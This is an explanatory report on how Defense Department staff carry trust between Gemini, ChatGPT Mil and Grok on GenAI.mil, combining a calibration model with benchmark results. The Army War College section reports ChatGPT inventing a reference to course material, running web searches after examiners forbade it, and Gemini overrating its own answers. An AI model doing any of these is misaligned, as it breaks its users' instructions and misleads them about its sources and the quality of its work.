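# Trust Across Several AI Chatbots Used Side by Side in Defense Organizations

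## The tools in use and the meaning of trust in each

Staff in the US Defense Department can put the same question, such as which rule governs a travel claim, to three chatbots on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial generative AI tools. The chatbots are Google's Gemini for Government, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Grok for Government runs on the Grok models of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the department lists it under the vendor name Starshield AI. Each chatbot combines a large language model with an interface, search functions, rules and safeguards. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes fluently whether or not the content is correct. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the department's news service, Lopez wrote that staff could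 now get "a first, second and third opinion."

Having three chatbots to consult helps most when the user knows how reliable each one is. An officer who had used the portal since it opened had nine months of experience with Gemini when the other two chatbots were added, and none with them. She could judge the new chatbots by their own answers, which takes time, or start from her opinion of Gemini. Researchers studied this choice with alarms, autopilots and other automated aids long before language models existed. Defense staff now face it with the tools they use for planning, logistics and paperwork.

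### Which tools, and since when

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only tool, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government both went live on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that day. The portal serves more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. (Under an executive order the Defense Department now also goes by Department of War, and its press releases carry that name.)

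Many earlier sources misdate the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, mostly because writers mistook announcements for launches. The Department of War signed its agreement with xAI in December 2025 and aimed for deployment in early 2026, according to the department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the company as "joining the other frontier AI labs" on the portal, although work on a version of ChatGPT suitable for sensitive government data had only begun that month. The trade site HODL FM then listed Grok as already available, and Konrad Defense reported that both tools would join within weeks. In late April, DefenseScoop (2026) still described them as planned. Even after the launch, SecureWorld (2026) counted three new models in 24 hours but named only two. Anything staff said about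 GenAI.mil before 31 August 2026 therefore refers to Gemini.

The three tools appear to have remained the only ones on the portal through November 2026. Use has grown since the department counted 1.7 million unique users over the first nine months. In late September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. That officer's organization, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office in November. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also mentions a plan to add new models to the portal, but it cites the old count of 1.7 million users, so the plan may be the one the department carried out in August. Anthropic's Claude, which officials had once promised for the portal, stayed off it after a dispute over contract limits. The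 company's request for a rehearing in court was still pending in mid-November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

Several of the military services had tools of their own before the portal existed:

- NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2024 as an experiment on the department's unclassified network. When GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force gave users three weeks to move their work elsewhere before it shut the tool down, DefenseScoop reported. Whether the shutdown kept to that schedule is unclear.
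- CamoGPT, an Army tool. By January 2026 the Army had turned it back into a research and development platform and offered soldiers the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace for everyday use, according to DefenseScoop (2026).
- Ask Sage, a commercial platform. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* groups it with the other two as an earlier military AI product, which does not settle whether units still use it.

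The Navy ordered its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026. Staff who moved came to Gemini with habits they had formed on other tools.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means a user's belief or attitude that a tool will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. An officer who could see at a glance whether an answer was right would not need to trust the tool. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the tool's answer. Trust and reliance often go together, but an officer who doubts a tool may still accept its answer because a deadline is close, and one who trusts it may check every line because her commander requires it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance.

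Reliance is calibrated when it matches how often the tool is right on the task at hand. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tool A answers 95 of every 100 questions about travel rules correctly and Tool B answers 70. Checking an answer against the regulation takes five minutes and always exposes a mistake. A mistake that slips through costs thirty minutes of rework. Over 100 questions the officer then loses the following time:

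| | Accepts every answer | Checks every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A (5 wrong) | 5 × 30 = 150 minutes | 100 × 5 = 500 minutes |
| Tool B (30 wrong) | 30 × 30 = 900 minutes | 100 × 5 = 500 minutes |

She loses the least time by accepting Tool A's answers and checking Tool B's. If she accepts Tool B's as well, she over-relies on it: 30 wrong answers go into her paperwork, and she loses 400 minutes more than checking would have taken. If she checks everything from Tool A, she under-relies on it and wastes 350 minutes. The break-even point is an error rate of 5/30, or one wrong answer in six. If both tools' error rates were on the same side of that point, she could treat their answers the same way.

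An officer who accepted 70 of Tool B's 100 answers at random and rejected the rest would not be calibrated, because she would let through about 21 of the 30 mistakes and throw away about 21 correct answers. How much she should check also depends on the task. If a missed mistake wasted ten hours instead of half an hour, the break-even rate would fall below one in a hundred, and she should check both tools.

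Trust transfer is a change in trust in one tool caused by experience with, or news about, another. It happens when the officer first uses Tool B with expectations based on Tool A. Those expectations may be right, but they mislead her when the tools differ in a way that matters for the question and she has not noticed.

### How two tools can differ

The most obvious difference between the tools is the model. Google, OpenAI and xAI each train their own, and tests measure how much the models' performance differs on given tasks. Users form views on these differences without tests. One defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for search and ChatGPT for text-based work.

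Two tools with the same model can still differ in grounding, the documents or search results a tool bases its answers on. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, the Army's chatbot for recruiters, which draws on a curated set of approved Army processes and system guidance. A recruiter who gets good answers from it about which waiver an applicant needs has evidence about those documents at least as much as about the model, and little evidence about a general chatbot without them. Grounding can also change while the tool's name stays the same. CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER, the department's policy search service, would move to GenAI.mil on 26 June 2026, so the portal did not have the same policy documents behind it in May and July.

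Guardrails are the limits that a vendor or an organization sets on what a tool will answer or do. Some are written into contracts. OpenAI's contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Others take effect in the conversation, when a chatbot declines a request. An officer can learn from a refusal where a limit lies, but almost nothing about how accurate the tool is when it does answer. She may still see the refusal as a weakness and prefer a tool that gave her a fluent reply.

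The rules on what data users may enter differ more between the portal's tools and their public versions than among the portal's tools themselves. The defense official who spoke to Nextgov said that controlled unclassified information "cannot be on a commercial model," so the department had a separate environment built for ChatGPT Mil. The rules also vary by service. Navy guidance allows controlled unclassified information on the portal but forbids personally identifiable information and protected health information, Military Times reported. The familiar name creates a risk of its own. The department advertised ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience," and an officer who has learned that she may paste a supply document into ChatGPT at work could do the same at home with the public ChatGPT, where it is forbidden.

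Finally, even a careful record of a tool covers only the version the officer used. Grok for Government offers three modes, Auto, Fast and Expert, and an officer who formed her opinion in Expert mode may be using something rather different when she switches to Fast. The department has said that ChatGPT Mil will gain features over time, and any vendor can replace the model inside a tool without changing the tool's name. SecureWorld also questioned whether the military versions differ in substance from the commercial products or keep the same faults behind a government login page.

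### One portal, one accreditation

None of these differences is easy to see from the login page, where the most prominent official fact about the three tools is that all are accredited at Impact Level 5 (IL5). The Defense Department uses impact levels to decide what data a cloud service may store and process. IL5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that needs specific safeguards, but it does not cover classified work.

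The checks on a new model concern security. A former defense official described to Nextgov how the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the model's environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. The official's account mentions no test of how accurately a tool answers questions, such as those about travel rules, so a tool could pass every check and still often be wrong.

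The department's wording makes security and reliability easy to confuse. In its release for the opening of the portal, the Department of War wrote that all tools on GenAI.mil were certified at IL5 and "secure for operational use," and in the next sentence that Gemini's grounding in Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable." The security claim covers every tool on the portal, while the reliability claim covers only Gemini. Search cannot ensure reliable outputs, because a model can misread a page or find a bad one. In August the department announced ChatGPT Mil as "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use," and it used the same words for Grok in a second release that day. Neither August release repeated the claim about search. A reader who saw all three releases could easily think that the department had vouched for the accuracy of each tool.

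Staff reach all the tools through one address, under one set of data rules and with one endorsement from leadership. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce in December that AI should be part of their daily routine and that "it should be your teammate," in the singular. According to an article from Joint Base San Antonio, posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth assured staff that the new tool was legitimate. Staff had good reason to believe this, but it is a judgment about whether they may use the portal, and it applies to every tool the department adds later. No published study appears to have asked staff whether they also take it as a judgment about accuracy.

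If they do, the officer can make two errors. First, she may carry confidence over to a weaker tool. After months in which Gemini's answers about travel rules proved correct, she stops checking, and she does not start again when she asks the same kind of question of a tool that gets more of them wrong. In the worked example, this error results in the loss of 400 minutes and the 30 mistakes in her files. Second, she may carry distrust over to a stronger tool. After a bad week with one chatbot, or news about the offensive output of the public version of Grok, she checks everything from all three or stops using the portal. Since a tool can be better at one task and worse at another, the same officer can make both errors with the same two tools.

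The second error, trusting a good tool too little, is harder to discover. Wrong answers that she accepts tend to come back to her as rejected claims or corrections from another office. If she keeps checking a good tool, she will at least find few errors and may check less over time. If she stops using it, she gets no more evidence about it, and her opinion can stay wrong for as long as she holds the post.

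## Theory: when carrying trust from one tool to another is reasonable

An officer who opens ChatGPT Mil after nine months with Gemini must start from some estimate of how often it will be right. Her experience with Gemini should usually count toward that estimate, but less than it would if the two chatbots were the same. A simple statistical model can be used to calculate how much weight to give it. Insurers reason in a similar way when they weigh a small group's claims record against the average for everyone they insure.

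### The common part and the tool's own part

Let m be the accuracy the officer expects of an average chatbot on one kind of question, such as travel rules. Being on GenAI.mil is no reason to raise m, because the known checks before launch concern security. A tool's true accuracy can differ from m for two reasons. All chatbots may do better or worse than she expected, perhaps because travel rules change too often for any of them to keep up. The tool may also have strengths or faults of its own, such as a search function that finds the current regulation. In the model, these are a common part, which is the same for every tool, and an own part, which differs from tool to tool. Both average zero and vary independently of each other.

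The quantity that matters is r, the common part's share of the variance:

r = common variance / (common variance + own variance)

Suppose the officer knows from long use that Tool A's accuracy is a. The gap between a and m mixes the common part with A's own part, and she cannot separate them by looking at A alone. On average the common part accounts for the share r of the gap. Tool B has the same common part, and she knows nothing about B's own part, which averages zero. Her best estimate for B is therefore

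m + r(a − m)

"Best" here means having the smallest average squared error among estimates that change linearly with a. The table below shows how the estimate depends on r when m = 0.80 and a = 0.95. Its last two columns use the invented figures from the travel-rule example, five minutes for a check and thirty minutes for a missed mistake.

| r | Estimate for Tool B | Expected loss over 100 answers if she accepts all | Loss if she checks all |
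|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 600 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 0.3 | 0.845 | 465 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 1 | 0.95 | 150 minutes | 500 minutes |

At r = 0 Tool A's record has no bearing on Tool B, and at r = 1 the tools are equally accurate. Accepting B's answers becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 0.22, so even a modest common part can justify some trust in a tool she has never used. Bad experience with Tool A lowers the estimate for B in the same way. If Tool A had been right only 60% of the time, r = 0.3 would give an estimate of 0.74 for B.

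This assumes she knows Tool A well. If she has checked only 20 of its answers and found 19 correct, part of that record is luck, and she should first pull the observed 0.95 toward m. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the standard formula for this. If we assume for this example that the accuracy of such tools has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the estimate for Tool A falls to about 0.89. With r = 0.3, the estimate for Tool B is then 0.826, just under the break-even accuracy of 0.833, so she should check B's answers after all.

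The value of r also depends on what the officer already knows. Suppose tools differ from one another by about five points, and her uncertainty about how well chatbots in general handle travel rules is about ten points. The variances are 25 and 100, so r is 0.8. If a good published test then reduces that uncertainty to two points, r drops to about 0.14. Tool A's record was useful mainly as evidence of how hard the questions are for any chatbot, which the test has now measured. An officer who has used only one tool cannot work out r from her own experience, because she has never seen how much tools differ.

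*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) sets a stricter standard. In an experiment with one AI assistant and three unrelated tasks, it treats a complete reset of belief before each new task as the rational benchmark, which is r = 0 in the terms used here. That is defensible for tasks as different as grammar checking and travel planning, although someone using the assistant for the first time might reasonably expect a good system to be good at several things. The same benchmark would be hard to defend for two chatbots that answer the same question about the same regulation.

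### How a wrong transfer lasts

Even a reasonable estimate for Tool B can be wrong, so it matters how fast experience corrects it. A common model represents a belief as counts of imagined past successes and failures. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey of such models, describes starting with an expected number of each and adding one to the matching count after each new result. The estimate is the number of successes divided by the total.

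Suppose the officer treats the 20 answers she checked from Tool A, 19 of them correct, as if they had come from Tool B. B is right 70% of the time. After she has checked 20 of B's own answers, of which 14 are correct on average, her expected estimate of B's accuracy is (19 + 14)/(20 + 20) = 33/40 = 0.825. After 100 checked answers it is 89/120 = 0.74, still above B's true accuracy. Her expected estimate takes 18 checked answers to fall below the break-even accuracy.

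A more cautious transfer would help her learn from the answers she checks. With r = 0.3 and the ten-point standard deviation assumed above, her estimate of 0.845 would still be uncertain by nine or ten points, so it would carry only as much weight as about 11 correct answers in 13. On average, two checked answers would then take her estimate below the break-even, and after 20 it would be 25/33, or 0.76. Full transfer therefore makes her estimate too high and leaves her too confident in it.

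These calculations count only answers that she checks, and a user who trusts a tool checks less. If she picks the answers to check at random, the 20 checks that bring her down to 0.825 cost her the following:

| Share of B's answers she checks | Answers she receives before 20 checks | Wrong answers among them | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Half | 40 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
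| One in ten | 200 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

The evidence is the same in each row, but when she checks one answer in ten, she needs 200 answers to gather it, and about 54 mistakes get into her paperwork meanwhile. At thirty minutes each, those mistakes take up 27 hours, while checking all 200 answers would have taken less than 17. Because her estimate is high, she checks few answers and so gets little evidence that would lower it.

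Other offices will send back some of the 54 mistakes, which gives her evidence she did not look for. But they may do so weeks later, when she no longer remembers which tool wrote the text. Correct answers never come back, so to work out an error rate from the returned mistakes, she would have to keep count of every answer she used.

Real users also don't follow this arithmetic exactly. They revise their trust more slowly than it requires, at roughly half the required rate in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. They may also give failures more weight than successes, which *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) allows for by weighting the two separately. If the officer counted each failure three times, her estimate after 20 checked answers would be 33/52, or 0.63, which is below B's true accuracy of 0.70. In the long run it would settle near 0.44. Weighting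 failures heavily corrects excess trust quickly, but it then leads users to trust the tool less than its accuracy warrants.

### Why misplaced distrust also lasts

Suppose Tool B is right 90% of the time but gives two wrong answers in the officer's first five. She now puts its accuracy at 0.60 and goes back to Gemini. If she had checked 20 more answers, which would have taken 100 minutes, her expected estimate would have risen to 21/25 = 0.84, enough to justify accepting B's answers. Because she has stopped using B, her estimate stays at 0.60. With three chatbots behind one login, she can give up on a tool with almost no effort, so this error is easy to make.

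Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe the same mechanism, in which people avoid an option they wrongly believe to be bad, so they never get the information that would correct them.

The effect can appear even if the user does not abandon the tool completely. Denrell considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result is good but only once more if it is bad. The true average is zero, yet the learner's final average is negative about 59% of the time, because ten more tries dilute a lucky start and one more try does little to dilute an unlucky one. A similar pattern holds for learners who follow Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine a prior belief with evidence. Their beliefs are right on average,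 but in his simulations between 53% and 58% of them ended up below the starting expectation.

The same theorem also covers the reverse case, in which learners take more samples after a bad start than after a good one and so overestimate the option on average. This fits an officer who has to use Tool B whatever she thinks of it, and who checks it closely when she has doubts and rarely when she has none. If her first few checks go well by luck, she checks less, and those results keep a large influence on her estimate of B.

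In the theory, overestimation usually corrects itself, because people keep choosing an option they overrate and soon learn how good it is. But a chatbot's fluent wrong answers look the same as its right ones, so an officer who uses a tool daily without checking its answers learns little more about its quality than one who has stopped using it.

Asking colleagues helps less than it might seem. Denrell points out that buyers avoid products with poor reviews and review only what they buy, so negative reviews last longer than positive ones. Negative opinions of a chatbot could also outlast positive ones within a unit if only the people who still use the tool have anything new to report.

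### Accuracy, refusals and data rules

The size of r depends on which property a user carries over. For accuracy it is often substantial. If Gemini handles a certain kind of travel question well, the relevant rule is probably clear and easy to find, which helps ChatGPT Mil too. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading models it tested had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions about military law and ethics. Here m matters more than r, because an estimate close to the average will be about right for any of the leading models. Where tools depend on different documents or search functions, r should be lower.

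For refusals, r should be low between vendors, because each vendor sets its own guardrails and the difficulty of a question does not force them to agree. Johns and colleagues described the refusals in their test as "highly idiosyncratic" to particular models. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates from 45% for one of xAI's models to 95% for one of OpenAI's on the same set of military questions. (The researchers work for a company that builds military models, chose questions likely to provoke refusals, and did not test the GenAI.mil versions.) An officer whose request one tool has declined has little reason to expect the same from another vendor's tool. A refusal needs no checking, so one attempt is usually enough to learn whether that tool will decline too.

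However, the fact that a chatbot answers a request does not show that the use is allowed. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reported that the announcement of ChatGPT Mil permitted planning but did not specify whether this included operational planning, targeting or decisions about the use of force. When NOTUS asked, an official replied that the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at IL5 but did not address those uses. Staff cannot infer the permitted uses of ChatGPT Mil from its certification or from what Gemini or Grok will answer.

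For data rules, r is close to one inside the portal, where one set of rules covers every tool, and zero outside it. An officer who has learned the rules on Gemini can apply them to Grok for Government, but not to the public version of either tool. But each vendor makes its own promises about what happens to the data afterwards. According to Military Times, OpenAI has said that it does not use data from GenAI.mil to train its public or commercial models, but that statement does not bind Google or xAI. Staff can read the data rules, so they do not need to estimate them.

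### Where the model falls short

The model's most serious weakness is that it assumes each tool has a single accuracy. A tool may be right 95% of the time on travel rules and far less often on supply tables, and the officer's record with Tool A covers only what she asked it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a more capable tool can therefore give worse results in use. In its example, one AI model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at everything else gives it only arithmetic and gets only correct answers. After watching the second, the user concludes that it is good at mathematics, asks it about single-variable calculus too and gets wrong answers.

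One survey used pairs of questions from 79 benchmark tasks to study how people generalize about a model's abilities, and most randomly chosen pairs produced no change in belief. People therefore limit their generalizations, but those limits don't always match the limits of the model's abilities. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) reports a compatible result for a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Models of trust that let it vary by task predicted people's trust better than the prevailing models did.

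An officer who moves to both a new tool and a new task should therefore discount her earlier experience twice, once for each change. Suppose the correlation between the tools is r = 0.3, and a tool's lead on travel rules predicts half as large a lead on supply questions. If the discounts simply multiply, Tool A's lead of 15 points on travel rules predicts a lead of about two points for Tool B on supply questions, or 0.82 instead of 0.80. That difference is small, so in practice she should start with no opinion of B on that task.

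The model also considers only how often each tool is right. Two tools that are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same questions or on different ones, which determines how much a second opinion is worth. The model does not account for biased checking either. An officer who checks only the answers that look odd will see a higher error rate than the tool's actual one, and an officer who checks only the easy ones will probably see a lower one.

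Finally, the model assumes a tool's accuracy is fixed, although vendors replace the language models inside their tools. The same formula still applies if the officer treats the new version as an untried tool. For the new version, r is probably high but below one, so she should keep most of her opinion but hold it less firmly. She can do that only if she knows the version has changed.

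## Tests of how far the models differ

Published tests provide measured error rates to replace the invented ones for Tool A and Tool B. These tests cover the language models inside the tools, mostly in their commercial versions. The Gemini, GPT and Grok models scored within a few points of each other on some tasks and about twenty points apart on others, and a model that led on one task could trail on the next.

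### Facts, searches, documents and images

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared fifteen models on four kinds of task:

- Recall: 2,104 short factual questions, such as the boiling point of a chemical, which the models had to answer from memory.
- Search: 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps to answer, with a web search tool.
- Documents: requests to summarize, rewrite or answer questions about a document of up to roughly 24,000 words, using nothing else.
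- Images: about 1,500 questions about photographs, charts and other pictures. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the essential facts and contradicted none of them.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models. The margin of error is about two points in the first three columns (three for Claude on documents) and about three in the last.

| Model | Recall | Search | Documents | Images |
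|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 41.8 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 25.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 17.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro led Grok 4 by 18 points on recall and GPT-5 by six points on search. It was level with GPT-5 on documents, where the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both. Grok 4 was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on recall but 15 points behind on documents and 18 behind on images. On these figures, an officer who judged Grok and ChatGPT by their answers to factual questions would overestimate how well Grok summarizes a regulation compared with ChatGPT.

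No model got more than 47% of the image questions right. At the launch of GenAI.mil, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that its models could "even analyze video or imagery at unprecedented speed" (Federal Times, *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use*, 2025). The models also differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% of answers versus 60%), but more of its answers contradicted the facts (43% versus 35%). A user who moves from Gemini to GPT-5 therefore has a little more reason to check for omissions.

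These spreads give rough values for r, the common part's share of the variance. If the officer is unsure by about ten points how well chatbots in general do a task, the spread among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 gives an r of about 0.8 for search, 0.6 for documents and 0.4 for recall and images. Three models are too few for precise figures, but the order is plausible because models with the same search tool can find much the same pages, whereas what a model remembers depends on how its vendor trained it.

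Models from the same vendor differed as much as models from different vendors. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5 but scored 15 points lower on search and 20 points lower on documents, possibly in part because of different default settings. Grok 4 Fast got 16% of the recall questions right and Grok 4 got 59%. An officer therefore can't tell much about a tool's accuracy just from knowing that it runs "GPT" or "Grok".

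Reputation is also a poor guide to how the models differ. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* quotes a February letter in which more than 30 civic groups accused Grok of "persistent and escalating failures related to accuracy, neutrality, and safety." Grok 4's test scores support the complaint about accuracy for documents and images, but not for recall or search, where it scored close to GPT-5.

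### Wrong answers and refusals to guess

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model that lacks the answer declines or hallucinates, which means stating something false as fact. The next table gives the percentage of questions each model declined and the percentage of its remaining answers that were wrong.

| Model | Recall: declined | Recall: wrong when it answered | Search: declined | Search: wrong when it answered |
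|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 | 22.4 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.3 | 35.7 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| Grok 4 | 7.9 | 36.4 | 5.4 | 20.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 14.0 | 64.5 | 16.9 | 11.8 |

One way to measure how often a model answers when it should abstain is to take the recall questions it did not get right and count the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. That share was about 94% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for Grok 4, 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 70% for GPT-5. It was only about 20% for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. GPT-5 mini got only 16% of all the recall questions right, but it declined two thirds of them, so it gave fewer wrong answers than any other model.

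This matters for the transfer of trust between chatbots because people who use a tool that often declines to answer can come to treat an answer as a sign that the model has good grounds for it. An answer from Gemini 3 Pro is not such a sign, because the model answered nearly everything.

Whether the gaps should change what the officer does depends on the break-even error rate, which was one wrong answer in six in the travel-rule example. On search, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude were below that rate and Grok 4 was above it. If she accepted Grok 4's answers because she had learned to accept Gemini's, she would lose about 612 minutes to rework over 100 answers, modestly more than the 500 minutes she would spend checking them all. On recall, the gaps between models were much larger, but every model was wrong more than one time in six. An officer who had rightly learned to check one tool's answers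 would lose nothing by checking the others' too.

Her own questions will probably be easier than these, because Cheng and colleagues kept only recall questions that five openly available models had all failed. On easier questions, all the tools might fall below the break-even rate.

The test also has a conflict of interest, because Google researchers built it and Gemini models graded the recall and search answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers for recall, and human reviewers checked them. These choices could favor Gemini, but others work against it. For example, the search set leaves out every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. When the researchers had a mixed panel of Gemini, GPT and Grok models grade the recall answers, the rankings stayed the same. This gives some reassurance about the grading, but not about whether the questions were chosen fairly.

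### Military knowledge

The ranking changed when the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave four commercial chatbots its oral examination. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.2 and Claude 4.6 in spoken conversation (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). The panels chose two or three questions from the official list of 12, asked impromptu follow-ups, and graded strategic thinking, communication and the use of course concepts.

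All four models passed. On a scale where 3.33 is a B+ and 4.0 is an A, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38 each, and Gemini 3.28. Claude's lead was statistically significant, while the other three, whose vendors are now on GenAI.mil, scored too close together to rank. Claude did best here even though its 4.5 version had been the weakest of the four vendors' leading models on recall.

The size of Claude's lead is less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis counted each category grade as a separate observation, 13 to 16 per model, although all the grades came from only eight examiners. The examiners also knew they were grading AI systems. Some faults came from the voice mode. Gemini's speech became garbled 10 to 15 minutes into each session, which would not affect an officer who types her questions.

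Both models made factual errors. ChatGPT described the outdated Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as the current way to set requirements for new equipment. Gemini gave the Army's idea of multidomain operations as the Joint Operating Concept, when the right answer was the Joint Warfighting Concept. ChatGPT also invented a reference to course material it had never had, and ran internet searches after the examiners told it not to. Gemini gave itself two As and an A-minus, while the faculty gave it two Bs and a B+, so a tool's confidence in its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

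The leading models differed even less on multiple-choice questions. Johns and colleagues wrote a test of military law and ethics with 519 three-option questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o both scored 95.4%, GPT-5 Mini 94.3%, Gemini 2.5 94.1% and Claude 4.5 Haiku 93.1%. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1%. The researchers did not test Grok, and most of the models they tested were small or old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

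With 519 questions, a gap of one or two points between the top models means little. Even strong models did worse on questions about the treatment of detainees and moral reasoning, so an officer who found one tool weak there would have some reason to doubt the others. The test may be easier than real use, since GPT, Gemini and Claude models wrote the questions from the source text, although people then checked them. An error rate of 5% would be low enough to accept answers about travel claims, but not about detainees, where one missed mistake could do far more harm than the loss of half an hour.

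### Foreign-policy advice

Some questions have no correct answer, and the models differ in what they recommend. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI built a test of such questions. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then changed the countries in each to produce 66,473 questions. They used these to test seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested the commercial ones in December 2024. They did not include Grok, either in this version or among the eight models in the later one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*.

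Differences between the models were statistically significant in the escalation scenarios but not in those on cooperation, intervention or alliances. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. When the scenarios included a middle option, such as threatening force, Gemini mostly chose that and no longer stood out as escalatory.

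These models are now old, and their successors may lean differently. The result still points to a kind of transfer that an accuracy score doesn't measure. A planner who has learned how far to discount one tool's advice about force might apply the same discount to a tool with a stronger leaning. The finding about the middle option means she could also misjudge a single tool, because its advice depends on how many choices she gives it. CSIS's web page for the benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, calls using off-the-shelf models for national security decisions "high-risk."

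In a newer test, the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict and political transition, asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral for advice on three real conflicts. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the systems had improved in a year, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points. An officer who got poor advice of this sort from one chatbot would be right to expect little better from the others.

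### Refusals

How often the models refused depended heavily on what the researchers asked. Johns and colleagues, who had reviewed their questions to keep out violent content, found that the leading models they tested almost never refused. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, the highest refusal rate was just over 4%. FitzGerald and colleagues chose requests to provoke refusals and found wide gaps in refusal rates between models, including models from the same vendor.

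Staff who mostly write memos and look up rules will probably see few refusals from any of the tools. The tools should differ mainly on requests that touch on weapons or violence, where the vendor's name is a poor predictor of whether a tool will refuse.

### From public scores to the tools on the portal

Officers on GenAI.mil may not be using any of the versions in these tests, because government versions can lag commercial releases. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes the head of Google's public-sector business as saying that the portal's users were getting Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported on 27 April that Gemini 3.0 Flash joined the portal at the same time. The War College panels had finished using the commercial Gemini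 3.1 by the end of March, when defense users had at most a preview of it.

The lag can also be zero. In *GenAI.mil: How AI Is Freeing Warfighters To Focus on the Mission*, a Google-sponsored article, a company manager said that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the portal on the day of its commercial release. The lag may therefore differ between models, and the other two vendors may add models at a different pace. A public score can be for a version that staff do not have yet or no longer have. None of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested came out in 2026.

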